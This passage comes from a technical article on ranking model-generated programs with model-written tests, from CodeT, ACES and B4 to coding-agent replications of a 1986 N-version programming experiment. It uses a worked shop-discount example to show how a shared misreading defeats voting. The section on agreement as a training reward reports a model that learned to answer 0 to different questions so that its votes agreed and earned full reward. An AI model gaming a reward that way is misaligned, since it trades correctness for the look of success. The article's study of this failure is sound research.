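| code-davinci-002 | 47.0 | 55.9 | 58.4 | 65.8 |

Counting tests alone did worse than not ranking at all for the two weaker models, but for the strongest model it did better than counting programs. The quality of a model's tests strongly correlated with its gain from CodeT. Tests from a better model also helped weaker ones. InCoder, a small open model, scored 34.4 percent on MBPP with its own tests and 50.3 percent with tests from code-davinci-002.

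AlphaCode-style clustering reached 55.1 percent with code-davinci-002, well below CodeT. Chen and colleagues attribute its weakness to trivial programs that return nothing or zero for every input. Their outputs match, so they can form a large group even though they pass few tests.

The gains were much smaller on hard problems. On CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, CodeT raised the share solved from 0.7 to 2.1 percent, although at least one of 1,000 programs was correct for 13.9 percent of the problems.

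### Weighing the tests

These were large improvements in 2022, but simpler rules have since matched CodeT in some comparisons. In *ACES*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied several rules to the same set of programs and tests. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote all of them, with about 200 programs and 500 tests per exercise. The table again gives the percentage of exercises for which the chosen program was correct.

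| Rule | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program, no ranking | 68.4 | 58.8 | 66.8 |
| MBR-Exec | 73.0 | 62.1 | 70.8 |
| CodeT | 78.0 | 67.9 | 71.9 |
| Test count | 80.5 | 69.5 | 68.6 |
| ACES | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.4 |

Counting passed tests beat CodeT by only four exercises on HumanEval and lost to it on MBPP. This result fits the trend in Chen and colleagues' table, where counting passed tests became more useful as the model improved.

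ACES, the researchers' own method, gives each test a weight. For ranking, a test is useful if correct programs pass it more often than wrong ones do. Sun and colleagues call the difference the test's discriminative power:

δ = *P(pass | correct program)* − *P(pass | wrong program)*

In the shop's example, a test that expects a $100 order to cost $90 has a δ of 1, since all six correct programs pass it and all four wrong ones fail. The $50 test has a δ of 0 because every program passes. The test that expects the $100 order to cost $100 has a δ of −0.75.

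Calculating δ requires knowing which programs are correct, so ACES estimates it from the other tests. It sets one test aside, ranks the programs by the rest, and checks whether programs that pass that test tend to rank above those that fail it. When it sets aside the test that expects $100, the three misread programs pass, but they rank below the six correct ones. There are 21 pairs of a passing and a failing program, and the passing program ranks higher only in the three pairs that include the stray program. Because that is less than half, the simpler of the two ACES variants gives the test a weight of zero.

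Sun and colleagues proved that this measure, minus one half, is on average proportional to δ. The proof assumes that a program's results on different tests are independent once its correctness is known, which is untrue of programs that share a misreading. The method also needs the other tests to favour correct programs overall. The table shows the stronger variant. The researchers used somewhat different settings for it on each benchmark, so part of its lead may come from tuning.

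In *Confidence-Gated Transductive Test Generation for Code Reranking*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) try to correct the expected results instead. They run sampled programs on each test input and take the most common output as the expected result. If fewer than 80 percent of the programs agree, the model writes new programs for that input, and their most common output becomes the expected result. A $100 order would trigger this step, because only six of the ten programs return $90.

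With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, the method put the right program first in 62.5 percent of tasks based on HumanEval+, each with only five candidate programs. The figure was 59.8 percent with the plain majority vote and 42.5 percent when the model reasoned out each expected result once. For this model, running programs clearly gave better expected results than reasoning out each one once.

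### Stronger models leave less to choose

With newer models on the same easy exercises, the choice of rule makes little difference. In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) sampled 50 programs per exercise from three Gemini 3-series models, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Their rule chooses the largest group of programs with identical behaviour. They found no statistically significant difference between it and either MBR-Exec or another output-based rule in any of the 18 combinations of model, reasoning level and benchmark.

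The paper reports that the best of these rules beat majority voting by 19 to 52 percentage points. But that form of voting discarded any program that crashed on even one generated input, and some of those inputs were invalid. A more useful baseline is the first program that had no syntax errors. The researchers' own rule was never more than 2 points better or worse than that. On average, the largest group contained 38 to 48 of the 50 programs, so a program picked at random would usually have come from it.

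The choice of inputs mattered more than the choice of rule. With Gemini 3 Flash on HumanEval+, the three rules selected a correct program for about 86 percent of exercises when they used only the examples in the description. They did so for about 97 percent when they used inputs that the model generated by first listing kinds of cases, such as an empty list or a list with duplicates. In the shop example, a rule based on outputs can separate the correct programs from those based on the misreading only if the inputs include a $100 order.

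### Searching for inputs that separate programs

*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds such inputs without using a model. Its method relies on symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and works out the conditions under which a program takes each path. A solver then looks for an input on which two programs behave differently. Given `total >= 100` and `total > 100`, the solver would find 100. If the solver finds no difference within a time limit, the method puts the two programs in the same group. It then returns a program from the largest group.

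In one LiveCodeBench exercise, the solver separated two programs with the input list 0, 0, −1. One program returned 0 and the other returned 1. Ten programs formed four groups, and all seven programs in the largest group were correct.

Across seven models with ten programs per exercise, this method chose a correct program for 82.6 percent of HumanEval+ exercises and 64.7 percent of LiveCodeBench exercises. CodeT averaged 79.3 and 61.1 percent, and a single program averaged 75.4 and 56.5 percent.

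Much of this advantage seems to come from a simpler step, which discards programs that fail the examples in the problem statement before comparing the rest. A person supplied the expected results in those examples. Without this filter, accuracy fell by 4.4 points on HumanEval+ and 4.0 on LiveCodeBench, which would put the method about a point below CodeT on HumanEval+ and roughly level with it on LiveCodeBench. The number of exercises in which most of the largest group was wrong rose from 35 to 64 on HumanEval+ and from 78 to 151 on LiveCodeBench. The solver can show that two programs disagree about a $100 order, but not which price the shop wants. One example in the request, "a $100 order costs $90", would eliminate all three misread programs.

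Chen and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2022. They added an example to each CodeContests problem and discarded the programs that failed it. Choosing at random among the remaining programs solved 9.9 percent of the problems, compared with 9.6 percent for CodeT after the filter and 3.2 percent for CodeT without it. Using CodeT after the filter did help on easier problems, raising the share solved from 43.6 to 49.6 percent on the introductory part of APPS, another collection of programming problems.

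### When correct programs are rare

If only a few of the sampled programs are correct, the largest group is likely to be wrong. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) tested several rules on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The open model gpt-oss-120b wrote 5,000 programs for each part of each problem, and the researchers could submit up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit as contestants.

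Submitting programs at random scored 300.1 points out of 600. Grouping them by their outputs and submitting from the largest groups first scored 299.9, so choosing by group size didn't help. Ranking groups by how often their outputs matched those of all the programs scored 314.2. The researchers then had the model compare the code of programs from different groups in pairs and ranked the groups by wins. This scored 446.8, which was enough for a gold medal and far more than either method based on counting agreement. Grouping still helped avoid near-identical submissions.

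*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a newer contest system that also groups programs for variety. In each of up to five rounds, it generates as many as 200 programs, selects up to ten that differ widely, and uses an evaluator's feedback on them to write the next batch.

### Using the chosen program to filter tests

CodeT uses tests to choose a program. ConVerTest, the method in *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026), instead uses the chosen program to decide which tests to keep. It is meant for developers who want tests before they have any code.

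The model writes outlines of tests, each with an input but no expected result. It completes each outline several times, and ConVerTest keeps the most common version. Separately, the model writes several programs, writes questions about possible mistakes in each one, and revises it. ConVerTest runs all the programs on all the tests and ranks the groups with CodeT's square-root formula. It then takes one program from the top group and keeps only the tests that program passes. In the shop example, the chosen program would use `>=`, and ConVerTest would discard only the test with an expected price of $100 for a $100 order.

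Taherkhani and colleagues tried this with three models on the harder tasks in BigCodeBench and on LBPP, a set of 161 Python problems. They counted a test as valid if the reference implementation passed it.

| Model | Tasks | Valid before filtering | Valid after filtering | Valid tests kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | BigCodeBench | 72% | 86% | 95% |
| Qwen3-Coder | BigCodeBench | 76% | 91% | 91% |
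| Gemma | BigCodeBench | 51% | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | LBPP | 77% | 84% | 96% |
| Qwen3-Coder | LBPP | 73% | 88% | 93% |
| Gemma | LBPP | 53% | 84% | 89% |

The filter removed many invalid tests and few valid ones, and coverage and mutation scores fell by no more than 2 percentage points. Without the step in which the model reviews and revises its programs, the filter discarded more valid tests because the chosen program was more often wrong.

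The researchers also examined why 100 tests were invalid. Of these, 28 expected behaviour that nobody had requested, and 19 misused a library function. A separately written program may well avoid such mistakes, so running the tests against it can expose them. Another 27 came from misunderstanding the task's logic or an edge case, and 12 from unclear or incomplete descriptions. The chosen program could easily contain the same error as one of these tests, in which case the test would pass.

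Like the tools that test existing code, ConVerTest can therefore discard correct tests. If the top group had implemented the shop's rule incorrectly, the filter would keep the one wrong test and discard the five that expect $90. The percentages in the table combine tasks where the chosen program was right with tasks where it was wrong, so they don't show how many valid tests survive when it was wrong, which is when a developer would need them most.

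## When agreement selects the wrong program

In the shop example, every ranking rule chose a correct program because the model usually read the discount correctly. Suppose instead that the model misreads the request more often than not. Of its ten programs, six wrongly use `total > 100` and four use `total >= 100`. Four of its ten tests check orders of $50, $99, $150 and $200, and all ten programs pass them. The other six tests check a $100 order. Two of them expect the correct price of $90, and four expect $100.

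| Group | Programs | Tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread (`>`) | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| Correct (`>=`) | 4 | 6 | 24 |

CodeT, a simple count of passed tests, and the rules that compare only outputs each return a program based on a misreading of the task. Weighting the tests doesn't help either. ACES would give both correct tests for a $100 order a weight of zero, because the four programs that pass them rank below the six that fail them.

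The rules pick different programs if most programs are correct but most of the $100 tests are wrong. With six correct programs, four based on the misreading, and the same ten tests, multiplying programs by tests passed gives the correct group 6 × 6 = 36 and the misread group 4 × 8 = 32. This plain product therefore picks a correct program, while counting passed tests picks a misread one, by eight tests to six. The square-root formula used in CodeT's experiments also picks the misread group, by 16 to 14.7, because it gives less weight to the number of programs.

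### More samples, same misreading

If the model misreads the request 60 percent of the time, a single program has a 40 percent chance of being correct. Choosing the more common reading among 11 separate programs lowers that chance to about 25 percent, and with 101 programs it is about 2 percent. A larger sample shows more reliably which reading the model produces more often, but not which one the shop intended. Adding tests has the same limitation. If the model wrote 400 tests in the same proportions, the misread group would still score twice as much as the correct one, and the correct group would be less likely to come out ahead by chance.

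By the same arithmetic, if the model interprets a task correctly 60 percent of the time, the majority answer from 101 programs is right about 98 percent of the time. Extra samples therefore help on some tasks and hurt on others, so the average score on a benchmark can level off below 100 percent.

In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) saw this kind of levelling off when they added tests. For each HumanEval+ exercise, they collected five programs of varying quality, one of them correct, and ranked them using model-written tests. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's tests put the best program first for 77.5 percent of exercises with five tests, 81.4 percent with 15 and 81.8 percent with 25. The benefit of extra tests seems to depend on which model writes them, since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, kept improving on the same exercises, from 78.4 to 91.6 percent. On MBPP, however, it levelled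 off at about 80 percent.

### The best rule for a table of passes and failures

A cleverer rule might seem able to rescue the four correct programs. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, worked out the best possible choice for someone who knows only which programs pass which tests. Their model has four unknown quantities:

- θₓ, the share of programs that are correct;
- θᵧ, the share of tests that are correct;
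- θ₁, the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test;
- θ₀, the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test.

A correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. The best rule considers every way of labelling the programs and tests as right or wrong, and picks the most probable labelling given the results. With *E* for the table of passes and failures, and *x* and *y* for the labels of programs and tests, Bayes' rule gives:

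*P(x, y | E)* ∝ *P(E | x, y)* × *P(x, y)*

Nobody can calculate this exactly, because it depends on how likely each value of the four unknowns was beforehand. The researchers therefore assumed that each unknown follows a Beta distribution, which belongs to a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They assumed that θ₀ is close to zero, as it usually is when errors in code and tests are unrelated, and that all values of θ₁ are equally likely. They also favoured large groups, as CodeT does.

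All correct programs pass the same tests, so the method needs to score only CodeT's groups instead of every possible labelling. Suppose a group contains *nₓ* of the *N* programs and passes *nᵧ* of the *M* tests. If the group is correct, all other programs are wrong. Let those programs have *n₁* passes in *e₁* runs on the tests that the group passes, and *n₀* passes in *e₀* runs on the tests it fails. The group's score is the product of four Beta functions, which gave the method its name:

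B(*n₁* + 1, *e₁* − *n₁* + 1) × B(*n₀* + 1, *e₀* − *n₀* + β₀) × B(*nₓ* + α, *N* − *nₓ* + 1) × B(*nᵧ* + α, *M* − *nᵧ* + 1)

A large β₀ corresponds to a belief that θ₀ is small, and a large α favours large groups. The researchers proved that the error in the resulting probabilities is limited by how far the assumed distributions are from the true ones.

They also proved when the simpler rules fail. Counting passed tests becomes reliable as the number of correct tests grows, but unreliable as the number of wrong programs grows, because one of them will eventually pass just as many tests by luck. The reliability of CodeT's plain product depends on each group's share of the programs multiplied by the number of tests the group passes. If the correct group has the larger product, the probability of an error approaches 0 as the model writes more programs. If a wrong group has the larger product, the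 probability approaches 1. In the first shop example, the products are 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for the correct group and 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 for the misread one, so more programs make an error nearly certain.

Chen, Hong and colleagues compared the rules on HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, using only problems for which the model had written both correct and wrong programs. Three versions of B4 with different settings beat CodeT by a relative 6.1 to 7.5 percent on average. On problems where fewer than half the programs were correct, the advantage was 10.1 to 12.0 percent. It was largest on the hardest APPS problems, where B4 chose a correct program up to 24 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for CodeT and 7 percent for a random choice.

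These gains show that B4 can find a correct minority when the wrong programs fail in different ways. Like CodeT, B4 assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently. It also assumes that each result depends only on whether that program and that test are correct, so wrong programs are not especially likely to pass the same tests. In the shop example, all six wrong programs pass exactly the same eight tests because they share a misreading. The B4 simulations set θ₁ to 0.4 and θ₀ to 0.1, based on an older model's HumanEval results. With those values, a wrong program would have less than one chance in a million of passing exactly those eight tests.

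B4 therefore selects the misread group. With α and β₀ both set to 10, as in the researchers' worked example, that group scores about a million times higher than the correct one. If the correct group were selected, it would mean that six wrong programs had passed all four wrong tests, which the assumption about θ₀ makes extremely unlikely. Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a misread problem can raise θ₀ and that similar errors can make wrong programs pass the same tests, but they leave dependent results to future research.

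### Measuring what the model believes

Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* that many of these rules estimate the same thing, the probability that a program is correct according to the model's own beliefs. MBR-Exec and AlphaCode-style clustering estimate it from how often another sampled program behaves in the same way. Test counting estimates it from how often the program passes a test suite sampled from the model. CodeT multiplies the two estimates.

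The two estimates would agree if the model's programs and tests followed each reading equally often, a property the researchers call code-test calibration. The second shop example lacks this property because 60 percent of the programs follow the correct reading but only a third of the $100 tests do. Real models also lack it. In experiments with three open models on three benchmarks, counting passed tests consistently chose better programs than MBR-Exec.

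Their second result is that partial credit improves an estimate's signal-to-noise ratio, which is the square of its average divided by its variance. A strict rule treats two programs as the same only if their results match on every test, while a soft rule uses the share of results that match. With *m* sampled test suites, the soft estimate's ratio is at least *m*² times as high as the strict estimate's, or at least 100 times with ten suites. On a set of Qiskit tasks, randomly chosen programs from GPT-OSS-120B were correct 42.0 percent of the time. Choosing programs with CodeT raised this to 51.3 percent, and a soft version of CodeT raised it to 54.1 percent. With another model, counting passed tests, which also gives partial credit, beat B4 on two of the three benchmarks and matched it on the third.

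These results require the programs and test suites to be independent samples from the model, which a developer can ensure by generating each one separately. A shared misreading doesn't violate this requirement, but it means that agreement among the samples is no longer evidence of correctness. In the first shop example, a misread program matches the ten programs' results 76 percent of the time on average, and a correct one only 64 percent. Soft scoring measures that difference with less noise. In the second example, it makes the selection worse, because the soft version of CodeT scores the misread programs at 0.51 and the correct ones at 0.46, while the original product score selected correctly.

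Menet and colleagues also analysed agents that revise their code and tests after each run. They compared the agent's attempts over *T* rounds with the best possible solution and proved a limit on the total shortfall:

*total shortfall* ≤ β√(*T*Γ) + *T*Δ

The first term covers what the agent can learn by running code, such as how a library behaves. In this term, β is a constant that depends on the number of possible answers and is unrelated to the earlier β. Γ measures the agent's total uncertainty about the test results. If Γ stays bounded, this part of the shortfall per round shrinks as the rounds continue. The second term doesn't shrink, because Δ represents what the description leaves unclear, which the agent can't resolve by running its own tests.

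To estimate Δ, the researchers gave Qwen3-235B ten rounds with its own tests and ten with the reference tests.

| Benchmark | First attempt | Ten rounds, own tests | Ten rounds, reference tests | Estimated Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, hard tasks | 33.4% | 33.1% | 63.8% | 30.7 points |
| Qiskit | 53.0% | 56.2% | 72.3% | 16.1 points |
| LeetCode | 24.7% | 72.1% | 72.1% | about 0 |

The LeetCode descriptions usually include example inputs and outputs, which probably explains the difference. When the researchers added such examples and a fuller description of the expected behaviour to the Qiskit tasks, the gain over the first round rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points.

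The gap measures more than ambiguity, because a model can also write wrong tests for a clear description, and the reference tests reveal answers the model can then fit its code to. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 wrote worse tests and gained almost nothing from them. The proof also assumes that what the tests reveal about a program is independent of what they miss. That can't be quite right, since a program that passes all its own tests can be worse than it looks but never better. Without this assumption the formula is no longer a guarantee, and the researchers advise reading it as a stylised description of how models behave.

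### What disagreement can prove

Two programs that return different prices for the same order cannot both be right. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this observation into a measure of error that needs no expected results. They define a model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two separately sampled programs return different outputs for a random input. Its error is the probability that one sampled program returns the wrong output. Whenever two outputs differ, at least one is wrong, so:

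*incoherence* ≤ 2 × *error*

In the first shop example, two programs drawn at random disagree about a $100 order 48 percent of the time. The model must therefore be wrong about that order at least 24 percent of the time, and it is actually wrong 60 percent of the time. This lower bound holds even when the programs' errors are correlated, but low incoherence doesn't imply a low error rate. If all ten programs used `total > 100`, the incoherence would be zero and every program would still overcharge.

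The researchers tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, with ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. At least two programs disagreed on 69 percent of the MBPP tasks where the model made any error, and on 66 percent of such HumanEval tasks. On tasks with no disagreement, the models' average error was 19 percent for MBPP and 5 percent for HumanEval, compared with 30 and 11 percent over all tasks. Errors were less likely when all ten programs agreed, but the size of the reduction depended on the benchmark, and the theory puts no upper limit on the error that remains.

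More varied programs exposed more errors. Raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, which makes its output more varied, increased the detection rate on MBPP from 54 to 81 percent. Generating 50 programs instead of ten increased it from 72 to 81 percent, at five times the cost.

Valentin and colleagues describe the method as free of false positives, which is true if each input has exactly one right output. When a request doesn't specify how to handle a case, such as the backwards range "5-1", two programs can differ without either being wrong, and the disagreement shows that the user needs to clarify the request.

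Menet and colleagues likewise used disagreement among an agent's latest programs to estimate Δ without reference tests. The estimates were 27.1 points for BigCodeBench and 11.7 for Qiskit, both lower than the gaps they had measured. Underestimates would be expected if some of the agent's programs agreed on a wrong answer.

### Agreement as a training reward

A ranking rule leaves the model unchanged, so a bad choice affects only one task. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model attempts many problems, each attempt receives a reward, and training changes the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. For code, the reward usually comes from trusted tests, but these are scarce, so some researchers reward agreement among the model's own answers instead.

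*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most common answer to 1, whether or not it is right. Training on the first shop example would therefore make a misreading that occurs 60 percent of the time occur every time. The correct minority answers would disappear, along with the disagreement that could have warned a developer.

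A model rewarded for agreement can learn to give the same answer to different questions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. All its attempts agreed, so it earned the full reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a similar collapse, in which the reward suddenly rose while accuracy on separate test questions fell.

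Such training still often works, and Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step combines adjustments from many problems into one change to the model. If the majority is wrong for unrelated reasons on different problems, the errors point in different directions and largely cancel out, while the adjustments from correct answers add up. On maths problems, they found that training on majority answers changed five models in nearly the same direction as training on true answers. The combined step still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of the 76 problems where the majority was wrong.

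Whether the errors cancel depends on how they are related. When the researchers reversed up to 30 percent of the true rewards at random, the direction of training stayed the same. When they reversed the same fraction by one rule for all problems, penalising the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, the direction changed. By this reasoning, an isolated misreading of the shop's discount would do little damage, but a habit of reading "or more" as "more than" would grow stronger with every problem that contained the phrase. Even without such a habit, training on true answers gave better final results.

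*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to code and tests together. One model writes programs and tests for each problem. A selection method (test counting, CodeT or B4) then picks a group of programs, which receive a reward. A test receives a reward if a program from that group passes it, plus a bonus for catching mutants of that program.

In the first shop example, the selected program would use `total > 100`. The test that expects a $100 order to cost $100 would receive the basic reward. It would also receive a bonus for catching the mutant that uses `total >= 100`, which is the correct program.

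The method helped on average, improving Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's code generation by up to 14.5 percent in relative terms without trusted tests or solutions, probably because the selected programs were right often enough. But Fan and colleagues found that a fixed selection rule became less accurate as training changed the model, a problem they call selector drift. When they used as few as ten problems with known answers to readjust B4's assumptions during training, the improvement rose to 21.6 percent, close to what training with trusted tests achieved.

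### Checking tests against known solutions

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids rewarding agreement. Each training problem comes with a known solution and trusted tests. The model learns to write both programs and tests, and its programs earn a reward only if they pass the trusted tests.

In the first stage, a generated test earns a reward if the known solution passes it. A test that expects a $100 order to cost $100 earns nothing, however many of the model's programs agree with it. This reward alone would encourage trivial tests, so in the second stage the model sees one of its own recent faulty programs and must write a test that the known solution passes and the faulty program fails. Seeing faulty code made tests worse in the experiments described earlier, but here a test that repeats the fault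 earns no reward. Training begins with the first stage because a weak model initially almost never writes a test that meets the second stage's requirement.

They also derived a condition for choosing programs by the number of tests passed. Let α now be the probability that a generated test wrongly fails a correct program. Let δ be the probability that a test passes the correct program and fails a given wrong one, taking the wrong program that is hardest to catch. If δ is larger than α and the tests are independent samples, then with *N* programs and *K* tests:

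*P(choosing a wrong program)* ≤ (*N* − 1) × exp(−*K*(δ − α)² / 2)

In the original shop example, where most tests were right, δ was 0.5 and α was 0.1. With ten programs, a hundred such tests would keep the risk below about 0.3 percent. In this section's first example, two of ten tests catch the misread programs and four reject the correct ones, so δ is 0.2 and α is 0.4. The condition fails, and adding tests makes the wrong program more likely to be selected. The first training stage is meant to lower α and the second to raise δ.

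The table shows the percentage of problems that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved with a single program, and with whichever of 16 or 32 programs did best on the model's own tests. TACO is a collection of programming problems.

| Training | TACO, one program | TACO, chosen by tests | LiveCodeBench, one program | LiveCodeBench, chosen by tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 18.7 | 28.6 | 43.0 |
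| Fixed examples | 18.9 | 27.3 | 32.1 | 44.7 |
| Two-stage | 24.1 | 35.4 | 37.0 | 48.8 |

The tests used in the second row had already exposed a faulty program and passed a check against the known solution, so the further improvement in the third row came from practising on the model's current mistakes. On LiveCodeBench, the untrained model's score rose to 46.0 percent when guided by the few tests published with each problem, compared with 43.0 percent when guided by its own tests.

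Solutions known to be correct are hard to find. Of TACO's 25,433 problems, only 6,318 had enough tests and a submitted solution that passed them all. Even a solution that passes every available test can be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes training problems in which many generated tests rejected most of the solutions labelled correct. Either the tests were wrong or the solutions shared a bug. The researchers couldn't tell which by counting passes and failures, so they dropped those problems.

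Xu and colleagues need the known solution only during training. When a developer later asks the trained model for code to calculate the shop's discount, the model writes its tests from the request and the candidate programs, and nothing outside the model checks whether a $100 order should cost $90.

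## How often model-written programs fail on the same inputs

To write a test for a $100 order, a model has to work out what the order should cost, which is the same problem it solves when it writes the pricing function. If separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, separately written expected results are probably wrong on the same inputs too. Several experiments have measured how often programs fail together.

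Extending these results from programs to tests is an inference. Ghanem, who cites some of the same experiments, calls it a hypothesis that models fail together as builders and testers. One reason for caution is that a test hides a fault only if its expected result matches the program's wrong output, whereas most of these experiments count two programs as failing together even if they return different wrong answers.

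However, models' wrong answers often match. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. If two models both chose a wrong option at random, they would match a third of the time. When two closely related Llama models were both wrong, they matched 97 percent of the time.

Long before language models existed, engineers proposed testing two versions of a safety-critical program against each other. They would run both versions on many inputs and accept any output on which the two agreed, so that nobody had to work out the expected results by hand. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, pointed out that this works only if the two versions rarely make the same mistake.

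### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It had to evaluate 15 conditions, mostly geometric, and combine them into 241 true-or-false outputs. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference implementation.

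Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of those.

To calculate how many such coincidences chance would produce, let *pᵢ* be the failure rate of program *i*, and *T* the number of inputs. If the programs fail independently:

*P₀* = the product of all the (1 − *pᵢ*), the probability that none fails

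*P₁* = the sum over *i* of *P₀pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*), the probability that exactly one fails

*expected coincidences* = *T*(1 − *P₀* − *P₁*)

For the students' programs this comes to about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment and its recent repetition. The students' programs therefore failed together about ten times as often as expected by chance.

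About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds the numbers. The students came from two universities, and every shared fault in the preliminary analysis occurred at both.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem might be harder for everyone. They also thought that debugging and testing might remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, the faults left in code that has passed its tests would be the ones another author is most likely to repeat.

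### The same task for coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with the original specification. They used five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with 23 models between them. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. Most of the others produced no usable program.

The researchers ran the 48 programs on a million inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, but the failures of the other 21 overlapped heavily.

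| Programs | Number | Coincidences expected | Coincidences observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1986 | 27 | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, all languages | 48 | 115 | 429 |
| Agents, Python | 18 | 24 | 419 |
| Agents, Rust | 17 | 5 | 419 |
| Agents, Pascal | 13 | 3 | 419 |

The excess of coincident failures over chance looks smaller for all the agents' programs together than for any single language, mainly because of one unusually bad program. It failed on so many inputs (10,469) that its chance overlaps with other programs' failures account for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences.

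The 21 programs that failed form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Such matches were only slightly less common when the two programs came from different agents or were in different languages. They occurred in 65 percent of pairs from the same agent and 55 percent of pairs from different agents, and in 63 percent of pairs in the same language and 55 percent of pairs in different languages.

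The matching programs may not contain exactly the same mistake. Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026) describes a rerun of two of the agents' programs, one written in Rust by Claude Haiku 4.5 and one in Pascal by GPT-5.1-Codex. Both had failed 421 times on the original inputs. On five new sets of a million inputs each, their failure counts matched once and differed by one or two the other four times, so the faults differ slightly, although a tester would hardly notice the difference.

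### The wrong circle

Most of the shared failures came from two of the 15 conditions. Both involve checking whether three points can fit inside or on a circle of a given radius. This requires finding the radius of the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many of the agents' programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

For a triangle whose angles are all less than 90 degrees, the two circles are the same. If one angle is 90 degrees or more, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the third point lies inside it or on its edge. For a triangle with sides *a*, *b* and *c*:

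*circumradius* = *abc* / (4 × *area*)

*smallest radius* = the circumradius if every angle is less than 90 degrees, and otherwise half the longest side

The points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) form a triangle whose longest side is 4. A circle of radius 2 centred on (2, 0) contains all three points, but the circumradius is 2.5. If the permitted radius is 2.2, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they don't. The error grows as the triangle gets flatter. With the third point at (2, 0.1), the smallest radius is still 2, while the circumradius is about 20.

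A program written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 first checks that no two points are further apart than the diameter of the permitted circle. In the example, the diameter is 4.4 and the largest distance is 4, so the points pass this check and the program then applies the wrong formula.

The mistake rarely affects the output. It matters only when the permitted radius lies between the two calculated radii. Even then, one of the conditions is met if any set of three points fails to fit, so the program still gives the right answer when another set really doesn't fit. Two hundred random tests can therefore easily miss the fault.

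A test writer who used the circumcircle would expect the same wrong answer as the program, and because the answer is either true or false, the two would match exactly. The test writer could avoid the formula by measuring the distance from (2, 0) to each point, which shows directly that the points fit.

Ron and colleagues attribute many of the coincident failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle condition is hard but clearly worded. Two conditions about angles are more debatable. The specification allows the angle to be measured in either direction, but the program rounds numbers before comparing them, so the direction can change the result in borderline cases. Some programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the angle in the opposite direction from the reference implementation, and the researchers counted the resulting differences as failures. The error in such cases could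 as easily be in the reference implementation as in the program.

### What voting gains

Combining programs can reduce failures even when the programs share faults. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs and counted a group as failing on an input only if at least two of its members failed. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Sixty-eight percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of the individual programs.

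Much of this gain came from outvoting the one very bad program. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, much closer to the groups' average of 131. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst program.

Voting did little to prevent failures from the common fault. The 5,452 groups that failed each did so on about 416 inputs, nearly as many as the 419 on which programs in each language failed together. In those groups, at least two members usually got the circle wrong and outvoted the correct program. If a developer used such a vote to set the expected results in tests, the faulty programs would pass them.

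### Twelve models and 224 problems

One specification with a notorious geometric trap may not be typical. In a study by Nogueira and colleagues, twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. Ghanem counts this study as a replication of the 1986 experiment, although it used different problems and a different statistic. Nogueira's team discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, and measured overlap in failures only among programs that failed at least one of the remaining tests.

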